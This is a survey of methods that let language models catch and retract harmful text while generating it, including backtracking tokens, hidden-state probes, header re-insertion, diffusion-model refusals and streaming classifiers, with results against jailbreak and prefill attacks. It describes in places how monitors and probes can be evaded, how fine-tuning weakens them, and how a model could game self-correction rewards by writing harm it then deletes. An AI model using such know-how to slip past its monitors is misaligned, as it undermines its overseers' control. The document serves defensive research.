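A full reset makes sense when the whole answer is harmful, but it is wasteful when a model has written several pages of good code and then adds one offensive comment. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to go back to any earlier point and replace only the faulty part. The model writes a backtrack token, copies out the faulty passage so that the software can identify what to remove, writes a replace token, then gives a safe version and carries on.

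BSAFE has separate tokens for each safety policy, such as toxicity or bias, so an operator can adjust the model's sensitivity to each one. A service for medical researchers could switch off the policy against giving medical information. Gemma 2 27B generated the 128,000 question-and-answer pairs used for training, with harmful sentences planted in otherwise normal answers and a correction for each.

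Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B by prefilling it with 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The model continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% after reset training, and 9% after BSAFE. The answers follow the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, so the comparison favours BSAFE. It still shows that a model trained to abandon bad openings may fail to react when a long answer starts well and then turns harmful.

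BSAFE training also made answers in general chat worse, which the first tests did not show. Scores in mathematics hardly changed. But some of the same researchers later compared a BSAFE-trained model with an ordinary one on general chat, using Gemini 2.0 as the judge, and the BSAFE model won only 28.2% of the comparisons. They attribute this to the synthetic training answers, which were generic and of lower quality.

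*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) changed both the data and the command. In its method, RLBF, the model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete, so it no longer has to copy the harmful passage. For the training data, the researchers start with a good answer written by the model they are about to train, insert a harmful passage, and teach the model to delete it and return to the original text. With this data, the model won 49.4% of the chat comparisons, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

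The second stage is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Another language model, the critic, reads each answer and determines the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
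| Leaves a harmful passage in place | −1 |

Sel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of several sizes on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chats. They ran the tests with and without harmful text planted in the middle of the answer.

| Training | Attack success, ordinary harmful requests | Attack success, planted harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
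| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Improved BSAFE data only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Training on planted harmful passages taught the models to remove them, but the models mostly left in place harmful text they had written themselves until they practised on their own answers through reinforcement learning. This fits Tsui's finding that mistakes planted by a researcher make self-correction look easier than it is. The result doesn't depend much on an excellent critic. When the researchers used a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, attack success on ordinary requests rose only to between 2% and 4%.

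The RLBF models scored within 0.3 percentage points of the instruction-trained models on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The main results do not include how often RLBF deletes harmless passages, which would be its form of over-refusal. RLBF reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 4.7%, but that baseline and three others in the same comparison are identical to figures Qi and colleagues had published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If Sel and colleagues took them from there, the before and after figures may describe different models.

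### Monitoring the hidden state and repairing in place

The methods so far all require the model to notice the problem and write a special token. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, leave the model unchanged and give the job of noticing to a small classifier. Their system, Self-Sanitize, works as follows:

1. At each token, the classifier reads the hidden state about 80% of the way through the model's layers and estimates the probability of harm.
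2. If the average over a window of five tokens exceeds 0.9, the system interrupts the answer.
3. It discards the newest ten tokens, which it had been holding back from the user.
4. It inserts an instruction to reconsider, which depends on the type of harm, and makes the model continue from the last words that the user has seen.

The inserted instruction suggests using filler words such as "um" to make the switch read more naturally. A user would see a short pause before the answer changes direction.

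Fu and colleagues tested Self-Sanitize only on privacy, using requests meant to extract confidential text from a prompt, guess personal details about the writer of some comments, or recover information from an earlier conversation. Averaged over four models, correct guesses of personal details fell from 45% to 3%, and recovery of earlier information fell from 28.8% to 1.7%. The check described in *LLM Self Defense*, which judges finished answers, reduced correct guesses only to 22%. Self-Sanitize increased generation time by about 2% and the wait for the first token by about 8%, with almost no effect on general chat quality.

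The classifier was about 97% accurate and usually fired within ten tokens. It took longer on Llama-2's answers, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model's wordy, flattering introductions. If they are right, the classifier may not have been late, because the harmful content also began later. The more serious limitation is that the training and test examples came from the same collections. Wang and colleagues found that probes with near-perfect scores under those conditions often failed on new data, so the 97% accuracy may not hold for other kinds of request or harm.

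### One answer under each design

Suppose a model is writing a useful answer that should be 520 tokens long. After 400 harmless tokens it writes a harmful sentence of 20 tokens, and the harm is recognised at the end of that sentence, a recognition delay of 20 tokens. A safe version of the sentence would also take 20 tokens, and the rest of the answer another 100. In the table, wasted tokens are those the model writes that do not appear in the final answer. The recovery example assumes a 25-token refusal.

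| Design | Wasted tokens | Total tokens written | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | 0 | 445 | 400 useful tokens, the harmful sentence and a refusal |
| Reset | 421 | 941 | Complete and safe |
| BSAFE | 42 | 562 | Complete and safe |
| RLBF | 22 | 542 | Complete and safe |
| Self-Sanitize, holding back 20 tokens | 20 | 540 | Complete and safe |

The reset discards 400 good tokens, and writing that many again takes about five seconds at 80 tokens a second. BSAFE writes the harmful sentence twice and adds two control tokens. RLBF adds only the control tokens. Self-Sanitize adds none, though the model has to read the inserted instruction and the answer so far, which is much quicker than writing them. Self-Sanitize usually holds back ten tokens, so it would leave the first half of the harmful sentence in the answer.

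The result is different for a disguised request, because the answer may be harmful from the beginning. If the model recognises this after 20 tokens, a reset wastes 21 tokens and RLBF wastes 22. There is no good text to save, and after a reset the new answer doesn't have to follow on from a compliant opening. Targeted deletion is more useful for occasional lapses in long answers to ordinary requests.

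### Text that the user has already read

All of these counts describe the final answer. If the service streams its output, the user may have read the deleted passage before it disappeared, and deleting it after it was displayed does not reduce their exposure.

Harmful text that appears before the model restarts matters less if the user never wanted it. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and briefly sees an insult, the harm is small, and the corrected answer is better than the original. But a user who asked for dangerous instructions can copy them from the screen or record the stream, and a program that receives the text automatically will have stored it.

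The reset design has the most trouble with streaming. The model can write a reset token at any point, so no text is certain to be final until the answer ends. To guarantee that users never see discarded text, a service has to hold back the entire answer, and then it could just as well run a separate classifier on the finished text. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the average delay before the model starts writing text that the software will keep. It doesn't include the wait for the answer to end.

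Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer for RLBF, with software that removes deleted tokens before they reach the user. Their measurements suggest that the buffer could not be very small. They replayed RLBF's corrections in the older BSAFE format, which copies out each deleted passage, and found that RLBF used an average of 79.1 fewer tokens per correction. Nearly all of that difference comes from leaving out the copy, so the average deletion must have been roughly 80 tokens. A buffer of that size would delay the first word by one second if the model writes 80 tokens a second, or by about three seconds at the slower speeds the researchers seem to assume. It would also be too small for longer deletions.

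Fu and colleagues designed their system to address this problem. Holding back ten tokens delays the text by an eighth of a second at the same speed, and the system never deletes anything the user has seen. But it can't repair harm that its classifier recognises more than ten tokens late. These buffers also don't help with an open-weight model that people run on their own hardware, because those people control the software that removes the deleted text and can switch it off.

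### Recovering inside hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can also learn to recover within its hidden reasoning, which avoids the conflict with streaming. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to do this in *Self-ReSET*. They argue that earlier training relied too much on unsafe passages written in advance by someone else, which cover few of the mistakes a model actually makes and go out of date as training changes the model.

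The method collects new mistakes the model makes during training. A guard model labels every token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe. When two unsafe labels appear in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the fragment. The model later has to continue from that fragment, and gets a reward if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, is also not a refusal. The store has a size limit and drops its oldest fragments first.

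The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On difficult jailbreaks from a collection called WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 56.0% of the time before training, 82.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 95.1% after Self-ReSET. RECAP, an earlier method that starts the model from unsafe reasoning prepared in advance, reached 80.2%. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell slightly, from 98.8% to 96.4%, but its mathematics scores did not fall.

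Self-ReSET did much worse against H-CoT, an attack that gradually works harmful intent into reasoning that looks harmless. With Self-ReSET, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attack in only 23.5% and 37% of cases, though no other method tested exceeded 10.5%. A model can recover only from reasoning it recognises as unsafe, so this training mostly fails when an attack disguises the harm in the reasoning as well as in the prompt.

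### Learning to write harm in order to retract it

Rewarding a model for correcting itself could teach it to write more harmful text to correct. If a corrected answer earns as much reward as one that was harmless from the start, the model has little reason to avoid the mistake. This would make the training counterproductive for a model that streams its answers, or one whose raw output an attacker can read, because the harmful text could be read despite the correction.

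The first precaution is to avoid training the model to write the harmful passage. In their first stage, Zhang and colleagues leave the unsafe fragment out of the training loss. The second stage looks riskier, because its preferred answer contains an unsafe opening $u$, followed by a reset and a safe answer $r$. But the rejected answer starts with the same opening and continues with unsafe text $v$. DPO depends on the difference between their log probabilities, and the opening cancels:

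$$\log P(u\,r \mid x) - \log P(u\,v \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x, u) - \log P(v \mid x, u).$$

So the objective does not directly reward unsafe openings. It doesn't discourage them either, because neither kind of pair compares an answer that opens unsafely and then resets with one that is safe from the start.

The reward in RLBF is similarly neutral. A safe answer earns +1, and so does a harmful passage that the model deletes and replaces well. If corrections succeed with probability $c$, a harmful start that the model always deletes earns on average

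$$c - 0.2(1-c) = 1.2c - 0.2.$$

At $c = 0.95$ this is 0.94, against 1 for an answer that was safe from the start, so the model loses only 0.06 by erring. Sel and colleagues say that the reward encourages the model to write safe text from the start, though this pressure fades to nothing as the model gets better at correcting itself. Giving corrected answers a somewhat lower reward would preserve this pressure.

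When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens so that one RLBF model could not retract its text, attack success rose from 1% to 18%. The same model had scored 24% with instruction training and 22% with reinforcement learning that had no backtracking. RLBF had therefore made the model's first attempts only slightly less harmful. Most of the safety came from deleting harmful text after it was written, so a service that displays text as it is generated would lose most of the benefit.

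The reset experiment also suggests that learning to reset did not make the Llama model's first drafts worse. With a very strong bias against the reset token, its unsafe rate doubled to about 3%, which is still below the 5.2% of the model trained without resets. However, the bias may not have prevented every reset.

There is better evidence for a related problem, in which the model comes to depend on a bad start. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), which introduced RECAP, varied the share of harmful training prompts that came with unsafe reasoning already filled in. When all of them did, the model did not learn to begin reasoning safely on its own, and it was less safe than when only some of them did. The benefits of training on a mixture carried over to ordinary prompts, where RECAP eventually did better than training without the unsafe reasoning.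 Qi and colleagues had taken the same precaution by leaving half of their recovery examples without a harmful opening.

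## Any-Depth Alignment: prompting a fresh refusal decision during the answer

Training a model to interrupt itself changes its weights. Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead uses the refusal training a model already has. That training works best right after the assistant header, the formatting tokens that open the model's turn, so ADA inserts the header again partway through an answer. The model then often refuses, even after hundreds of harmful tokens.

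### Why a second header changes the outcome

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far and $H$ the header. Normally the model chooses its next token from $P(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})$. After an insertion it chooses from

$$P(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}, H).$$

Both distributions depend on the same request and the same partial answer. In the first, the most likely next token is one that continues the harmful text. In the second, the model is at the start of a turn, where it was trained to choose between answering and refusing, and it can now use the harmful text as evidence for that choice.

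A new turn also ends the unfinished sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept listing ingredients until it reached a full stop, and a header would have removed the need to finish the sentence first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the header itself, because refusal training has tied it so closely to refusals. Ending the sentence may also explain part of the effect, and their behavioural tests don't separate the two explanations.

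In one example, they used a transcoder, the kind of tool Anthropic's researchers used on Haiku, to follow seven refusal-related features in Gemma 2 through a harmful answer. The features were almost inactive until the inserted header, then rose sharply on the word that names the model's role and on the line break after it. The transcoder came from the base version of Gemma 2 and the answer from the chat version, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

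### Reading harm at the header

To see when a model's hidden states start to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, Zhang and colleagues collected about 22,000 harmless answers and 11,000 harmful ones. They read the hidden state at various depths, both at the last token of the answer and at an inserted header. They then plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions, using a method that tries to keep similar states close together.

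At the end of the prompt, the harmful and harmless cases overlapped. As the answer grew, the header readings separated into distinct groups, while the readings at the last written token stayed mixed. The overlap at the prompt fits the idea that a disguise can keep a model from recognising harm until it starts to answer. But a two-dimensional map can hide differences in the full hidden state, and Cunningham and colleagues did find usable differences there with their prompt probes.

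Linear probes on the full hidden states are a better test. The researchers cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. Probes on the header exceeded 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested and were more accurate than probes on the last written token at every layer. The role word was often the best position to probe. Even inserting the single word "assistant" worked much better than inserting a line break.

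The header contains no information about the answer, and the model computes the header's hidden state from the text before it. The evidence of harm must therefore already be somewhere in the hidden states of earlier tokens, and the header seems to gather it in one place. The hidden state of the last written token, by contrast, has to help choose the next word.

A single ordinary token is also a rather weak baseline, because a monitor can use more than one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that monitors which take the highest score of any one token raise false alarms over isolated alarming words. Requiring several stretches of text to support the verdict improved detection by 35.55% over strong earlier monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *AERIC* (2026) describes another monitor that reads ordinary tokens with no inserted header, and it increased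 average latency by only 2.34% in a test with 63 harmful prompts on Qwen3-8B. So the header is a convenient place to look for harm, but probably not the only good one.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed the signals for harm and refusal token by token through a prefill. They measured how far each hidden state pointed towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" for harm, or "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal. If $c$ is that measurement, the score is

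$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless conversations. Both scores fell as the harmful prefill grew longer. By its end, refusal had dropped to about zero, the harmless average, while harm was still above zero and remained detectable as the model went on writing.

This supports the central claim of ADA for prefill attacks, where the model still has information about the harm but no longer tends to act on it. But the request in these attacks is in plain words, so the model could have recognised the harm at the start. The defence by Yang and colleagues depends on that early recognition. It records both signals at the original header and raises the refusal signal again when it falls, but it stays off if the model didn't register the request as risky at that point. This check comes too early for a disguised request, whereas at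 a header inserted later the model can also use the text of the answer.

### A trial refusal or a probe

ADA comes in two versions. The first, called Rethinking, needs no training and works as follows:

1. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a branch of the answer. The branch reuses the model's stored intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to process the conversation again.
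2. The software inserts the header in the branch, and the model writes up to 20 tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the main answer and gives the refusal to the user. Otherwise it throws the branch away and the main answer continues.

An answer of 1,000 tokens with a check every 100 needs ten trials, and up to

$$\frac{1000}{100} \times 20 = 200$$

extra tokens, or 20% more writing. Checking every 25 tokens would raise this to 800 tokens, or 80%. The user sees none of the discarded text but somebody has to pay for it.

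The second version, the linear probe, doesn't write anything:

1. The software makes a branch and inserts the header, as before.
2. The model processes the header in a single pass, and the software reads the hidden state at one header token in a chosen layer.
3. The software stops the answer if the probe classifies this hidden state as harmful.

Each of these checks takes about as much computation as writing one token, so 40 of them add roughly 4% to the computation for a 1,000-token answer. Zhang and colleagues timed the probe at about 25 milliseconds, with 2 to 3 MB of extra memory, however long the answer was. A guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB to read a 10,000-token answer. With a check every 100 tokens of that answer, the probe would take 2.5 seconds in total. The guard's time per check grows in proportion to the text, so its 100 checks would take about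 25 seconds. Much of this gap comes from making the guard reread everything at each check, and a guard that kept its intermediate results would be faster.

The interval also limits how soon the system can react. If harm starts just after a check, the model can write up to 25 more tokens before the next one, or up to 100 at the longer interval. Holding back that many tokens in a buffer would keep them from the user. These limits assume that the probe fires at the first check after the harm starts. The tests with prompt attacks record only whether any check fired, so a stop after 25 tokens and a stop after 500 both count as a successful defence.

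### Harmful prefills and prompt attacks

Well-trained models seldom write long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. It answered every request in four standard sets, averaging over 3,500 tokens per answer. They then used the opening of each answer as a prefill for the models under test.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. Recovery training, Qi and colleagues' method, teaches a model to refuse partway through an answer. Self Defense prompts the model to judge its own text. The prefill column gives the range over the four sets.

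| Defence | Refusals after a 500-token harmful prefill | Average success of four prompt attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 76.5% | No check |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 62.5% | No check |
| Self Defense | 95–99% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91–95% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96–100% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| ADA, Rethinking | 79–94% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
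| ADA, linear probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed near 100% on every model tested, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Recovery training had only covered harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, so it unsurprisingly became less effective with longer ones.

The 0.4% in the last column counts only what the probe flagged on XSTest. Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts without any added check. The probe can only stop answers, so users of the protected model would still get those refusals. On seven sets of ordinary questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, the probe flagged 1.8% of answers in one set and at most 0.3% in the others. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% on one of the knowledge tests.

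Prompt attacks leave the answer to the model under test. Two of the four attacks were the suffix search and AutoDAN. The other two, PAIR and TAP, use a second model to reword a request again and again in response to the replies, and TAP explores several lines of rewording at once. The software checked every 25 tokens. These are averages over the four attacks on 50 AdvBench requests:

| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
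|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Rethinking can only draw on a model's existing tendency to refuse. It works well on the Llama models and badly on Ministral, which had little resistance. The probe depends much less on that tendency, and Zhang and colleagues take its success on weakly defended models as a sign that these models have a strong internal sense of harm that they don't express. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the probe learned its distinction from labelled examples, and the model itself may not use that distinction.

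The paper's main result, an average attack success rate below 3%, is for AdvBench. On JailbreakBench, the other set used for these attacks, the probe's averages ranged from 3.5% on Gemma 2 to 8.0% on Qwen2.5. On Qwen2.5, the suffix attack alone succeeded 18% of the time. Granite Guardian, the best guard model, did better than the probe on all five models in JailbreakBench. For prompt attacks, the reasons to use the probe are therefore that it needs little compute and raises few false alarms.

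Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to test because outsiders can't read its hidden states. Zhang and colleagues approximated Rethinking by adding a second assistant turn after the harmful prefill. This raised refusal rates to at least 90%, after they had fallen to between 0% and 15% as the prefills grew longer. Outside developers can't do this with newer Claude models if Anthropic rejects text placed in the model's turn, but Anthropic could.

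### After further training

Developers often fine-tune models, and this can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. After only 50 steps, the recovery-trained version's refusal rate on 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps. When they fine-tuned on harmful answers instead, the probe caught about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

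The results for prompt attacks were much less reassuring. AutoDAN got past the probe on Gemma 2 in 2% of attempts before the harmless fine-tuning, then in 34% after 100 steps, 50% after 500 and 44% after 1,000. The probe did better on Llama 2, where AutoDAN succeeded in at most 4% of attempts, although the suffix attack reached 18%.

This fine-tuning stores its changes in an adapter, a small add-on that software can switch off. Switching off the adapter while the model processed the inserted header made no difference on prefills. On Gemma 2, it reduced AutoDAN's success rate to 16% at 100 steps and 38% at 500, but not back to 2%. The stored results for the rest of the answer still came from the fine-tuned model, which may be why this helped only partly. A developer who fine-tunes a model should probably retrain the probe, or at least retest it.

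### False alarms over many checks

A check that runs many times during an answer has many chances to be wrong. Suppose each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A 1,000-token answer with a check every 25 tokens gets 40 checks, and if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{40} \approx 3.9\%.$$

That is about one harmless answer in 26. With ten checks, the rate would be 1%. Keeping the rate for the whole answer at 0.1% would require a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.0025% for each of the 40 checks.

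The errors are unlikely to be independent, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before. If the same few answers set off every check and no others set off any, the false-alarm rate for whole answers would remain 0.1%. The actual rate should fall between that and the rate for independent errors. Zhang and colleagues count a harmless answer as refused if any check flags it, so their low figures already include this accumulation. But their depth-by-depth results for harmless answers stop at 600 tokens, and a long report or program would go through many more checks than a 600-token answer. A late false alarm is also annoying because the user loses an answer that was almost finished.

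### Whose harmful text the probe learned from

The same misaligned GPT model wrote the harmful answers used to train the probe and the harmful prefills used to test it, while the harmless training answers came from two other collections. The probe could have learned to recognise that model's style, such as its eager openings and long numbered guides. It would then score close to 100% on the prefills and raise few false alarms on harmless answers, since other models wrote those. The bread-making questions in *False Sense of Security* showed that probes can learn wording instead of harm.

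In the prompt attacks, the tested models wrote their own answers and the probe still caught most attacks, so it must have learned something beyond one writer's style. The results for the fine-tuned Gemma 2 are less reassuring, because the probe still caught the GPT model's text but missed up to half of the AutoDAN attempts. Harmless answers written by the misaligned GPT model in the same manner would have been a useful control. The concern that the probe learned a writer's style doesn't apply to Rethinking, which has no probe to train.

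The scoring is rough in other ways. For models without a separate check, Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens after a prefill for phrases such as "I cannot". This search misses refusals that are worded unusually or come later, and it would accept a refusal even if more harmful text followed. In the prompt attacks, any answer that didn't trigger a check counted as a success for the attacker, even if it was useless or harmless. Some of the AutoDAN successes after fine-tuning could be of this kind. Yang and colleagues, who compared their own defence with both versions of ADA, used a separate classifier to judge whether each new continuation was harmful, which is a better measure.

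The attacks all targeted the model's refusals, and none tried to fool the probe. An attacker who knows about the probe could look for harmful answers that also get a low score from it. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes that attackers with access to a model's internals have reliably hidden unsafe states from other probes. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested a similar probe against attackers who knew about it, but said in a November 2026 note that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported.

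As with a model that judges its own draft, a second header has less to reveal if the answer keeps up the disguise.

Only someone who runs the model can use the probe, because it needs the model's hidden states. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove either version of ADA, so the method suits companies that serve a model from their own machines. Zhang and colleagues also suggest inserting the header just before an agent uses a tool, when stopping could still prevent the action.

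### Models that do not write from left to right

ADA needs a point where the text written so far ends and the unwritten text begins. A masked diffusion language model doesn't have one, because it may fix a token in the middle of the answer before it fixes the first. It starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. In each round, called a denoising step, it predicts a token for every remaining blank and fixes some of the predictions. It repeats this until no blanks remain.

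In *Beyond Token Positions* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues studied refusals in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. "Sorry" and "can't" were most often the leading candidates within the first 8% of steps and near the start of the answer. To find out whether the early step or the early position matters more, they inserted a compliant phrase at different places in a 128-token answer before the first step.

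| Model | No planted phrase | Phrase at the start | Phrase three quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 1.3% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

The figures are attack success rates. Position still matters a lot, but on LLaDA an early commitment had a large effect even near the end of the answer. One published answer has a refusal before the planted phrase and harmful instructions after it, so a test of the opening alone would have classified it as safe.

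Harmful answers also came close to containing refusals. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a refusal-related token was at some point the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions. The models made such a token final in only 4.1% and 2.0% of these answers, compared with 98% and 100% of safe ones. In LLaDA's unsafe answers, this refusal signal lasted an average of 7 steps before the model made a token final, compared with 21 in safe answers.

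The first pair of figures is less striking than it looks because the list of refusal tokens for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", which appear in many kinds of answers. Wang and colleagues removed words that were common in harmless answers, but those were answers to coding problems, where these words may be rare anyway. How long the signal lasts seems to be the better indicator.

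They used this in a decoding method called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment. At each position, the method adds up the probabilities of refusal tokens, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of compliant ones such as "sure", $m_{\text{cmp}}$. It fixes the likeliest refusal token if, for three steps in a row,

$$m_{\text{ref}} \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}} \ge m_{\text{cmp}} + 0.001,$$

and a refusal token is among the top candidates. The threshold $\tau$ comes from harmless prompts. The method acts only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions, and at most twice per answer.

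The gains were moderate. The success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models, tested on HarmBench requests, fell from 40.5% to 34.0% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% on Dream. PAIR still succeeded in 36% of attempts on LLaDA, down from 48%. Two human graders read complete answers from a smaller test and also found fewer harmful ones. Scores on arithmetic and news classification hardly changed, but neither task tests whether the method makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

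Fixing a refusal token in the first eight steps is an early intervention, but a model may need to intervene later if harm emerges as it fills in the rest of the answer. *A2D* (Jeung, 2026) describes training that lets a diffusion model end its answer when unsafe text appears. This training cut the success rate of the same diffusion attack from over 80% to 1.3% on LLaDA and to zero on Dream. The success rates Wang and colleagues measured for this attack were all far below 80%, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

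Diffusion models can also replace individual words. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes turning harmful tokens back into blanks so that the model can fill them differently. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) chooses which positions to revise by testing whether the hidden state at each one is closer to the average for harmful answers or for safe ones. If a service displays the text only after the last step, the user never sees the replaced words.

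## Constitutional Classifiers: a second model that reads the answer as it streams

Both versions of Any-Depth Alignment rely on the model under attack, while a separate classifier needs only the text. In January 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, a system in which one classifier checks the request and another reads the answer token by token as it streams to the user.

Sharma and colleagues built the system to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers to make such a weapon and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of limited use to them.

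### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts subjects into harmful and harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless ones include household chemicals, common medicines and school chemistry. The rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, an example Sharma and colleagues give in a summary.

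Language models turn these rules into training data:

1. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests covering each category and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software produces variations by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers add ordinary requests and answers, which they collected from contractors and not from users.

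Adding examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because they learned to distinguish harmless from harmful chemistry more precisely. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to read a request, placed inside a description of the task, and predict a verdict. It must also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private code, even for a harmless purpose, because the output classifier doesn't see the request and so could be unable to read a harmful answer written in that code. This rule also causes refusals for users with an innocent interest in ciphers.

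### Predicting how an answer will end

The output classifier is also a fine-tuned language model, but it has a value head, a small added component that turns the hidden state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it can score each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. The service stops the stream when a score passes a threshold.

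The classifier's task is to predict, from the part written so far, whether the full answer will be harmful. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let $p_t$ be the prediction after token $t$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ell \log p_t - (1-\ell)\log(1-p_t)\Big].$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its prediction and the label of the whole answer. The first term continues the classifier's ordinary next-token training, which stabilises learning, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

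Even the first token of a harmful answer therefore has the label "harmful". If 30% of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives that opening a score of 0.3. The score is a forecast, so it can rise before any harmful content appears, and in principle the classifier can have no recognition delay. However, a harmless opening gets a raised score because of what sometimes follows it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later addressed this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by training their probes with a different loss.

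The simplest choice for $p_t$ is the score at that token, $s_t$. But a service that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back if the next score would have been lower. In this invented example, an answer has six parts and the threshold is 0.8:

| Part of the answer | Score | Running maximum | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Text |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Text |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Text |
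| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The answer stops |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.85 | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Nothing |

Suppose the answer is a harmless history of an industrial accident, and part 4 names a poison. By the separate scores, the classifier is wrong only at part 4, but the user still loses half of the answer. The running maximum, $\max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$, counts the mistake at parts 4, 5 and 6, which raises the sum in the loss from 2.7 to 6.0.

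If the answer is harmful, the running maximum instead lowers the total penalty, from 10.9 with separate scores to 7.7. The classifier was right to stop at part 4, so its later scores make no difference to the user, but separate scores still penalise it for the low values at parts 5 and 6. Both methods count the low scores at the start, so both still penalise the classifier for recognising harm late.

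Training on the maximum from the beginning can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far receives any correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one measure to the other:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau.$$

They started with $\omega=0$ and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Both classifiers were more accurate when they predicted a verdict as text than when they used a value head, though the difference was smaller for the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues still chose the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

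### Two months of attacks on a prototype

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice known as red teaming. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the protected model and the starting point for the two classifiers.

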